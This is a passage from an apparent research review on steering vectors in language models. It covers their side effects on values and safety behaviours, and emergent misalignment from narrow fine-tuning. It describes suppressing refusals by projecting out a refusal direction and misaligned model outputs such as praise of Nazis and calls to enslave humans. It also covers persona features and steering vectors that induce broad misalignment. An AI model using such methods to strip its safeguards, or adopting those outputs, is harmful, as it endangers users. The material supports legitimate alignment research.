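The matrix entries are also averages over very different settings. Once Ong and colleagues subtracted each pair's average effect, the remaining differences between settings were mostly noise, so a company can't use the matrix to predict what will happen in tutoring specifically. The target effect can also change between settings. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found significant drops in the intended trait when the model summarised texts or wrote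 emails. If the side effects don't shrink as much as the target effect, the off-target ratio gets worse in those tasks.

### One pattern behind most of the changes

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. It runs from short, punchy answers to answers that show more initiative, give more examples and build up explanations step by step. Most vectors shift the model's answers some way along this range, whatever behaviour they are meant to produce.

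A habit of the judge doesn't fully explain the pattern, because these behaviours don't normally rise and fall together. In ordinary, unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Length doesn't fully explain it either, since it accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

A figure like 64% mostly reflects the large effects, though. Between 43% and 50% of the individual couplings came mostly from something other than the main pattern. On the Gemma models, these couplings included most of the effects on safety behaviours, so an engineer who checked only whether answers had become longer or shorter would miss them.

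Some behaviours are easier to disturb than others, and the size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vectors that make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue it has seen. When a vector built from one kind of cue was tested on another, the size of its effect depended on the new cue rather than the original one.

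### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Ong and colleagues found no support for a check that engineers often run on a new steering vector, which is to compute its cosine similarity with other steering vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Engineers expect a vector with low similarity to the refusal vector to have little effect on refusals. In the study, however, similarity to the refusal vector had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusals, and the data ruled out even a moderate positive correlation.

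Across all pairs of behaviours, plain cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variance in held-out side effects. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, and the best version differed between models.

Cosine similarity can't fully predict side effects, partly because it is symmetric and side effects are not. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Each pair has only one cosine similarity, so it can't predict a rise in one direction and a fall in the other.

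A small example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector is (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0. Suppose also that later layers pass both vectors on unchanged, and that the model's answers become more thorough along (1, −0.5) and disclose more uncertainty along (0.5, 1). The effect of a vector on a behaviour is then a dot product:

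- Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1.
- The thoroughness vector raises uncertainty disclosure by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5.
- The uncertainty vector changes thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5.

The direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction that reveals it, and cosine similarity compares only the first kind.

Asymmetry can be only part of the explanation, however. A symmetric measure has to get one of the two signs wrong in every opposite pair, but it could get all the others right. With 18% to 26% of pairs opposite, it could still predict 87% to 91% of these signs. The larger problem is probably that cosine similarity ignores what later layers do with a vector. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, one vector on Gemma 3 12B worked on other datasets although it didn't align with their vectors, while the vectors on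 Qwen3.5 9B aligned moderately but had no effect.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the vector through the network. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and recorded the residual stream at two layers, the one where they would add the vector and one four or five layers later. From these recordings they fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later state from the earlier one. They also trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which is a direction in the later layer that predicts the judge's score for behaviour $j$. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ is

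$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

The matrix maps the steering vector forward through the model, and the probe measures how much of the other behaviour is present in the result. Neither is fitted on steered text. For each of several methods, the table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual side effects of a vector the method had no measurements for.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
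|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe only, without $W$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the real steered activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The full forecast is clearly more accurate than cosine similarity, but it is still rough. Steering the model and reading the probes gives a similar score, so most of the error comes from the probes and little from $W$. The probes were trained on ordinary text, and steering can push the activations into states that ordinary text never produces. The method in the last row is the most accurate, but it requires existing measurements of many other vectors on the same model.

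The forecast is more useful for predicting the direction of a side effect than its size. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, its sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct in 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was correct in 66% to 75% of cases on its own top tenth, and the difference between it and the forecast was too small to distinguish from zero. The forecast's clearest advantages are therefore better ranking and wider coverage. It needs only a probe for the second behaviour, so it works even for behaviours that nobody can steer.

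Simply choosing the behaviours that other steering vectors disturb most worked better than the forecast for finding the largest side effects. An engineer could use that rule to decide which behaviours to test and the forecast to guess which way each will move.

### Steering values around the Schwartz circle

None of the 67 behaviours is a value in Schwartz's sense, so the matrix doesn't show whether less Achievement means less Power. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with a list of 20 values, which splits Schwartz's original ten more finely and adds a few, such as Humility. For each value, they used 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral about it. The target gain is how much more often the model picks the answer that expresses the value when it is steered.

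They compared two ways of obtaining a vector. The first, which includes CAA, derives it from the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The second trains a vector to make the model more likely to give the right answer, much as fine-tuning trains weights. They measured the match with the circle as the rank correlation between how similar two values' vectors are and how close the values are on the circle.

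| Method | Source of the vector | Gain, Qwen3.5 9B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B | Match with circle, Qwen | Match with circle, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Activations | 11.7 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| SAS | Activations | 10.0 | 19.9 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 9.4 | 17.6 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| OPT | Outputs | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
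| BiPO | Outputs | 8.9 | 6.3 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | Outputs | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

The methods also had different side effects. Steering towards one value with vectors from activations tended to raise its neighbours on the circle and lower its opposites. The rank correlation between closeness on the circle and the average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For vectors optimised on outputs, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama, where opposing values tended to rise more than neighbouring ones.

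Abootorabi and colleagues attribute this to how each method finds its vector. A vector averaged from activations reflects how the model represents achievement, including whatever that representation shares with other values. An optimised vector can be any direction that flips the answer, even one that has little to do with that representation.

The methods weren't always equally strong. On Llama, three of the four activation methods moved the target more than twice as far as the output methods did. The fourth, ODESteer, moved it by 6.6 points, close to the output methods' gains, and its side effects still followed the circle. On Qwen, most of the gains were similar. Strength therefore doesn't explain the whole difference in side effects, but it may explain some of it. On one of the two main measures, the size of the target gain predicted circle-like side effects almost as well as the match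 with the circle did, across all methods and both models.

"Raise" and "lower" are also relative terms. Some vectors raise every value, and some values rise under every vector, so Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change before looking for the circle. Suppose a vector for Achievement raises Power by 6 points, Tradition by 4 and Universalism by 2. Subtracting the vector's average of 4 leaves Power at +2 and Universalism at −2. Universalism therefore counts as suppressed, even though steering made the model choose answers expressing it more often.

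The subtraction is reasonable for testing how the side effects vary across values, but it removes any shift that all values share. A vector that raised every value by 10 points could get the same score as one that raised none. The results show that output-optimised vectors have less predictable side effects on values, but not whether they have more or fewer of them.

### Moving a model on a cultural map

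Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) measured the size of the spillover in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They used a map of cultural values that sociologists draw from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. They turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

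Dang and colleagues built a steering vector for each axis from half of their 600 dilemmas and tested it on the other half. Their entanglement ratio is the distance the model moves along the other axis divided by the distance it moves along the intended one:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

This is an off-target ratio with a single off-target value. At 0, the vector moves the model along only one axis, and at 1 it moves the model equally far along both axes.

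| Model | Vector alone | Vector with a prompt describing a person from the target country |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A vector meant to make a model more secular moved it about three-quarters as far along the self-expression axis as along the intended one. Adding the prompt reduced this ratio, most clearly in Llama, though Llama's ratio also varied most. The ratio also depended on the topic. With the vector alone, Llama's was 0.52 for legal dilemmas and 0.81 for workplace ones.

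The two axes are also related in people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries in the survey. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models' entanglement mirrors this. If both axes had the same spread, a country one unit higher on the first axis would on average be about 0.47 units higher on the second. The ratios for vectors alone are well above that, so the human pattern could account for perhaps 60% of the spillover. This estimate is loose because the axes don't have equal spreads, and because $E$ ignores direction, so it would also count a shift opposite to the human pattern.

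### When a neighbouring value is part of the meaning

A fall in Power after steering Achievement down counts as off-target, but it may be unavoidable. If the study assistant tells a pupil that trophies and titles don't matter, it plays down both success and status. An intervention that left the weight on status unchanged would produce different advice, and arguably wouldn't have lowered Achievement in the way the company wanted. A shift counts as part of the target's meaning if removing it would also remove part of the intended change.

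Resemblance to the human pattern is evidence for this but doesn't prove it. A correlation between values across people or countries shows that they often occur together, not that one can't change without the other. Fine-tuning lowered the Achievement ratings of Nie and colleagues' models with little change in the other values, which suggests that values are separable at least on a questionnaire. It is less clear whether they are as separable in written advice, because advice can express several values at once and a rating can't.

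Overlap in the training data can also make two values look related in meaning. Many of the arguments that Abootorabi and colleagues used were labeled with more than one value. If half the texts for Achievement also express Power, the Achievement vector will contain some Power, even if the model represents the two separately. They repeated the analysis with as many single-value texts as they could find, and these made up about half of the new set. The match with the circle for CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama, but didn't disappear. Part of the drop probably came from changing the texts, since the match also fell in the unsteered activations. The repeated analysis covered the vectors but not their side effects.

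Opposition between values can appear without any steering vector. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used prompts to set two values at once. The effects of similar values roughly added up, while opposing values traded off against each other. When prompts told models to reject two opposing values, such as Conformity and Hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other fell only slightly or even rose. This suggests that some of the tension comes from how models express values and would appear under any method.

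A model's values may also be connected in ways that people's aren't. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B a questionnaire on 17 values under many roles and steering settings. They used the answers to infer a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. They then compared it with a graph GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory.

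In one study, researchers steered Gemma and Llama with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and amplified one feature at a time. They compared two graphs of how a change in one value affects others, one derived from the model itself and one based on Schwartz's theory of human values. When a value changed, the values that the model's own graph marked as its consequences also changed in 57% of cases on Gemma and 74% on Llama, compared with 43% and 49% for the Schwartz graph. The model's own graph therefore predicted the side effects of steering better.

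Values that the model's own graph did not mark as expected to change still changed in 51% of cases on Gemma and 46% on Llama. The graph helped separate expected changes from unexpected ones on Llama, but hardly did so on Gemma. Steering a feature changed about 4 of the 17 values on average, whereas role prompts changed about 8 to 15. However, Kang and colleagues did not match the two methods for strength.

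To test whether the study assistant's fall in Power is a side effect of the vector, the company can rewrite the contrasting texts. If Power no longer falls and the advice about marks stays the same, the fall was a side effect. If Power still falls after every such change, the fall is more likely to be part of how the model represents lower achievement.

### Steering refusal, hallucination and bias

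Steering meant to make a model safer in one respect can also make it less safe in others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They suppressed refusals of harmful requests, as an attacker would, and tried to reduce hallucination and social bias. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets covering areas such as reasoning, moral judgement and social behaviour.

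| Steered behaviour | Effect on the target | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, suppressed | More than half of the possible change with the two best methods, except on Gemma | More sycophancy and more attempts to prolong the conversation; commonsense morality worse by up to 26% |
| Hallucination, reduced | Inconsistent between methods and models | Political answers shifted left on Gemma and right on Llama |
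| Bias, reduced | Less than 20% of the possible improvement | Unpredictable changes in hallucination on Gemma and Qwen |

Steering affected social behaviours most, with a worst case of 76%. These behaviours include sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking. Moral and political judgements were the next most affected. The typical change in both groups was above 10 percentage points on Llama and around 5 on the other two models.

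The side effects were hard to predict from the targeted behavior alone. Removing refusals made Llama agree with more toxic statements about social groups but hardly changed how often Qwen did. Two methods for reducing made-up facts in Llama had opposite effects on how often it made a related error, contradicting the text in the prompt. Reducing one form of bias in Qwen could increase another.

The two methods that worked best on refusal, DIM and ACE, don't add a constant vector. DIM removes whatever the activations already contain along the refusal direction:

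$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $v$ has length 1. The size of this change depends on the input, as it does for a LoRA adapter, and a token with no refusal component doesn't move at all. ACE works similarly but shifts the component to a typical value for harmless prompts instead of to zero. For each unit of side effect, these methods suppressed refusal 4.6 to 9.7 times as much, compared with at most 0.9 for the three methods that add a vector.

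That fits the prediction that input-dependent changes are more selective, but the support is weak because the methods also differ in which layers and tokens they change, and the ranking didn't hold for hallucination, where an additive method had the best ratio on Llama. An input-dependent change also isn't necessarily narrow, since DIM and ACE still affected nearly every other area when they suppressed refusal.

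A good ratio can also come from a weak intervention. On Qwen, a method called LAT had a ratio of 8.4 for reducing bias, almost as high as the best refusal result. But no bias method achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement, so LAT's side effects were at most about 2.4 points.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points in all of these experiments, but other studies found larger losses. Raj's steered models lost about 10 points on arithmetic problems, and in the cultural experiment, vectors alone lowered scores on a multilingual version of MMLU by 2.4 to 4.4 points. One difference is that Siu and colleagues' main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, so the model didn't have to write out a long solution that steering could disrupt.

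They also discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Removing this filter made steering more effective on refusal and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled. The filter may therefore explain some of the apparent robustness of reasoning. Steering only on relevant prompts reduced these side effects for refusal, but not for bias.

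Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition might explain the side effects. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, and steering one concept also changes others. They present this only as a possibility, since nobody has traced the side effects to particular overlapping features. Ong and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the simplest version of the hypothesis. If overlap between steering vectors were the main cause, their cosine similarity should predict side effects much better than it does.

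### Steering a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning a model may change how a steering vector affects it. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares pretrained and fine-tuned models that were steered to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. An overall score can hide this failure because it doesn't show which outputs steering suppressed.

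The paper suggests that this happens because fine-tuning makes the activations more anisotropic, meaning that they crowd into fewer directions. Unrelated behaviours would then overlap more, so steering against one would also affect others. This remains a hypothesis, but there is independent evidence that fine-tuning changes how a steering vector propagates through the model. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned a model to notice when someone had steered it. Added vectors still propagated through the layers almost linearly, but they ended up pointing in a different direction than in the original model. When the experimenters injected the change that the original model would have produced, the fine-tuned model didn't detect it.

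The intended effect can also weaken when a vector is moved between versions of the same model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this with vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. Base models given vectors from their instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned versions got between 28% and 74% of the gain that their own vectors gave. If the side effects transferred in full, a transferred vector would have a much worse off-target ratio than the original. A vector can also transfer unwanted behaviour from a fine-tuned model, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows with vectors taken from models trained on narrow harmful data.

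Instruction tuning weakens the pattern that makes the side effects of steering values predictable. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the match between CAA vectors and the Schwartz circle fell from 0.46 in the base version of Qwen3.5 9B to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version. An assistant like the one for pupils would normally run on an instruction-tuned model, so the circle is probably a weaker guide to its side effects than the base-model results suggest.

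## Broad misalignment from narrow training and from steering vectors

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Steering vectors can produce the same effect without changing the weights. Because both methods can cause it, emergent misalignment is a good test of how much a side effect's breadth depends on the method and how much on what the model already represents.

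### From insecure code to bad advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a judge model to score the answers for harm and coherence, so that nonsense didn't count. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

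Betley and colleagues used comparison models to narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code isn't enough to cause misalignment. Similar misalignment also didn't appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. They infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals, because models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

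Later datasets used bad advice in plain language. Turner, Soligo and colleagues created three, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covered eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any of them caused misalignment, while training on correct answers didn't. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car advice was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

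Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini when it rewarded wrong answers. This method only scores the answers a model produces, so o3-mini can't have picked up an attitude hidden in the wording of example answers.

Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when only some of the training examples are bad. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code answers were insecure, but for health advice, 25% bad answers were enough. The company with the study assistant might run this risk if many of its training answers told pupils not to bother revising, although none of these experiments trained a model towards a value.

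### What a single rate hides

The effect varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, and left out test items on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

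$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, gives 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, half of the possible increase. The average shift was 0.57 in Ministral 3 14B, between 0.20 and 0.31 in five other models, 0.08 in Gemma 4 31B and almost zero in Qwen3.8 27B. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts hardly shifted, so the test questions alone didn't cause the harmful answers.

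The results at both extremes call for some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may just be mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA adapters left much of it unchanged, so its result may be due to a weak intervention.

Domingues and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original experiment. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Deception shifted more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets, and the eight questions predicted it poorly. The misalignment rate on these questions is a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed overall, but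 a poor guide to how broad the change is, because breadth depends on which behaviours changed.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered along the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

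The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely after training on insecure code but less after training on bad legal advice.

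The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice then strengthens a malicious character, because this makes such advice more likely. The same character also behaves badly in conversations about money or politics.

Steering in both directions shows that the feature can cause misalignment and isn't only a by-product of it, but not that one feature is the whole mechanism. The toxic persona direction led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour of any fine-tuned model. OpenAI calls single-vector steering a "blunt instrument" that sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short, while fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly.

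Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a fine-tuned model simply turns into a villain. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's activations, using one minus the cosine similarity. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses the best layer in each case and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts.

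Prompted models didn't follow the same pattern. The table compares four models under three conditions: fine-tuning on insecure code, a system prompt telling them to be evil, and eight examples of evil answers.

| Method | Average correlation between distance and harm | Average harm score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.43 | 17.5 |

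The average for the system prompt covers values from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma, so prompting isn't uniform either. Still, the comparison is evidence against a persona that is equally active in every conversation. Li and colleagues didn't measure the toxic persona feature, so their results don't rule out a persona that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the training data.

### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

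Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a shared direction with a simpler method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on bad medical advice, which made 18.8% of its answers to general questions misaligned. They then subtracted the fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model's activations made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

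In the more informative test, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took the direction from a small medical fine-tune with nine rank-one adapters and removed it from an extreme-sports fine-tune with 336 larger adapters. They removed it the way DIM removes the refusal direction, and misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. If each dataset had created its own mechanism, removing the medical model's direction should have had little effect on the sports model. The result also makes it unlikely that the direction is an accident of one adapter's size or position.

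Other directions can also cause emergent misalignment. A single rank-one adapter caused it by adding a vector to the residual stream that had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the shared direction. The changes the two vectors caused in later layers were more alike, with a similarity of 0.42, so different vectors can have partly the same effect on the network.

Fine-tuning also seems to leave some existing directions in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model lowered that rate and raised its score on an honesty test above the original model's.

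Li and colleagues found that the shared direction doesn't extend to every dataset. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of about 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had about −0.04. They then removed different directions from the medical model:

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
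| Its own | 1.30% |
| From the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the misalignment. The transfer that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that several kinds of bad advice share a mechanism, but not that a single mechanism causes all emergent misalignment.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in the model's weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they identified a sparse set of weights that contributed to the bad answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. When they set these weights to zero before fine-tuning, the models still learned to give bad advice on the training subject, but became less misaligned on other subjects than they did with the weights left in place. Removing weights chosen with one dataset often reduced the misalignment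 from another, while removing random weights didn't help. The datasets were again medical, financial and sports advice, so this result doesn't extend to insecure code either.

### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay aligned otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train such a model. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work well, so they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on those subjects:

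$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + k\,D_{\text{other}}$$

Here $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual training loss on the bad advice, and $k$ sets the weight of the penalty. $D_{\text{other}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
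|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | Below 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

Diluting the data appeared to avoid side effects only because it barely changed the target behavior. The penalty removed the measured side effect at full strength, which shows that the model can represent the narrow habit. It also worked when the researchers trained a single steering vector instead of adapters, so even a constant shift can be selective if it is trained to be. With a weaker penalty, some models appeared narrow but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters, because the broad change was already present but too weak to show.

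Three further tests compared the narrow and broad solutions, each with a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

The efficiency test scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically with smaller parameters. For the stability test, the researchers mixed noise into the trained parameters $x$:

$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

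where $y$ is random and perpendicular to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level. Finally, they took the narrow models, dropped the KL penalty and continued training on the same bad advice. The models drifted back to broad misalignment. A narrow solution that was just as good, but that ordinary training happened to miss, should have stayed where it was.

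Surprisingly, the broad solution fits even the medical data better. The researchers tentatively suggest that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that its loss rises sharply when it fails to. Suppose a broad model gives each training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. A narrow model gives nine answers in ten a probability of 0.6, but fails to recognise the tenth question as medical and gives its answer 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.54, but its loss is also higher, at 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.92. An obvious objection is that language models rarely have trouble recognising a medical question. No experiment has yet shown that such failures cause the difference.

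In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for solutions with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They found none among the strong runs. This fits the idea that the training data favours the broadly misaligned solution, although the search could have missed an alternative.

These results strengthen the prediction that how broadly fine-tuning changes a model depends on the training data. When the data contain only bad examples, a broad change fits them slightly better than a selective one, whereas the held ratings in Nie and colleagues' data favoured a selective change.

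### Steering without changing the weights

If broad misalignment corresponds to a direction the model already has, it should be possible to produce it without changing the weights. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. He optimised four steering vectors, each on a single example, to make the model continue a programming task with malicious code. He then asked the steered model the eight questions Betley and colleagues had used.

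The vectors made harmful answers more likely. In samples of 100 answers about ruling the world, words containing "surveil" appeared 2 to 27 times, depending on the vector, and never without steering. The vectors often triggered refusals when used alone, so Dunefsky added another vector that suppressed refusal. The refusal-suppressing vector caused much less misalignment by itself, so suppressing refusal doesn't explain the result.

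The four vectors had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37 with one another, far above chance but too low for them to share a single direction. Steering strength also changed the kind of misalignment. For the one vector and question that Dunefsky examined closely, moderate strengths produced talk of suppressing dissent, while high strengths produced code and talk of hacking. The answers became narrower at high strengths, so stronger steering doesn't always produce broader misalignment.

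*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* directly compares steering with fine-tuning. Its steering vectors are the average difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned on insecure code and those of the original model on the same prompts. The table shows how often each version gave a coherent harmful answer on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The original models did so at most 4.3% of the time.

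| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

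Steering gave the higher rate in every row, and vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. So a model can give harmful answers without the altered weights. But fine-tuning produced these vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that misalignment can arise without weight training. Dunefsky's vectors are better evidence that it can.

The two methods also weren't matched in strength. All the steered models in the table used a strength of 3, which adds three times the average shift that fine-tuning caused at the steered layers. Changing the strength had a large effect on Qwen3.5 27B. At a strength of 1, which adds the average shift itself, the rate was 0.32%, far below the fine-tuned model's 19.8%. It rose to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. Only 4 of 313 answers were still coherent at 5, so the zero doesn't show that the model had become safe again.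 The paper's main comparison gives 23.3%, not 12.8%, for the same model at a strength of 3. One figure is above the fine-tuned rate and the other below it, so it's uncertain which method had the higher rate on this model.

A larger problem is that both benchmarks consist of harmful requests. The original models score close to zero because they refuse, so the scores partly measure how many refusals steering removes. Betley and colleagues found that lost refusals and emergent misalignment can occur separately. A steered model that answers dangerous requests might still respond harmlessly to questions about ruling the world or making money, which neither benchmark includes.

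Fine-tuning may also change more than a single vector can capture, even when adding that vector is enough to change the model's behavior. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small model on artificial sequences with two possible rules for answering each task, and treated one rule as "aligned" and the other as "misaligned". Adding a single direction to the aligned model cut its use of the aligned rule from 96% to 23%, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model raised that model's use of the aligned rule only from 55% to 64%.

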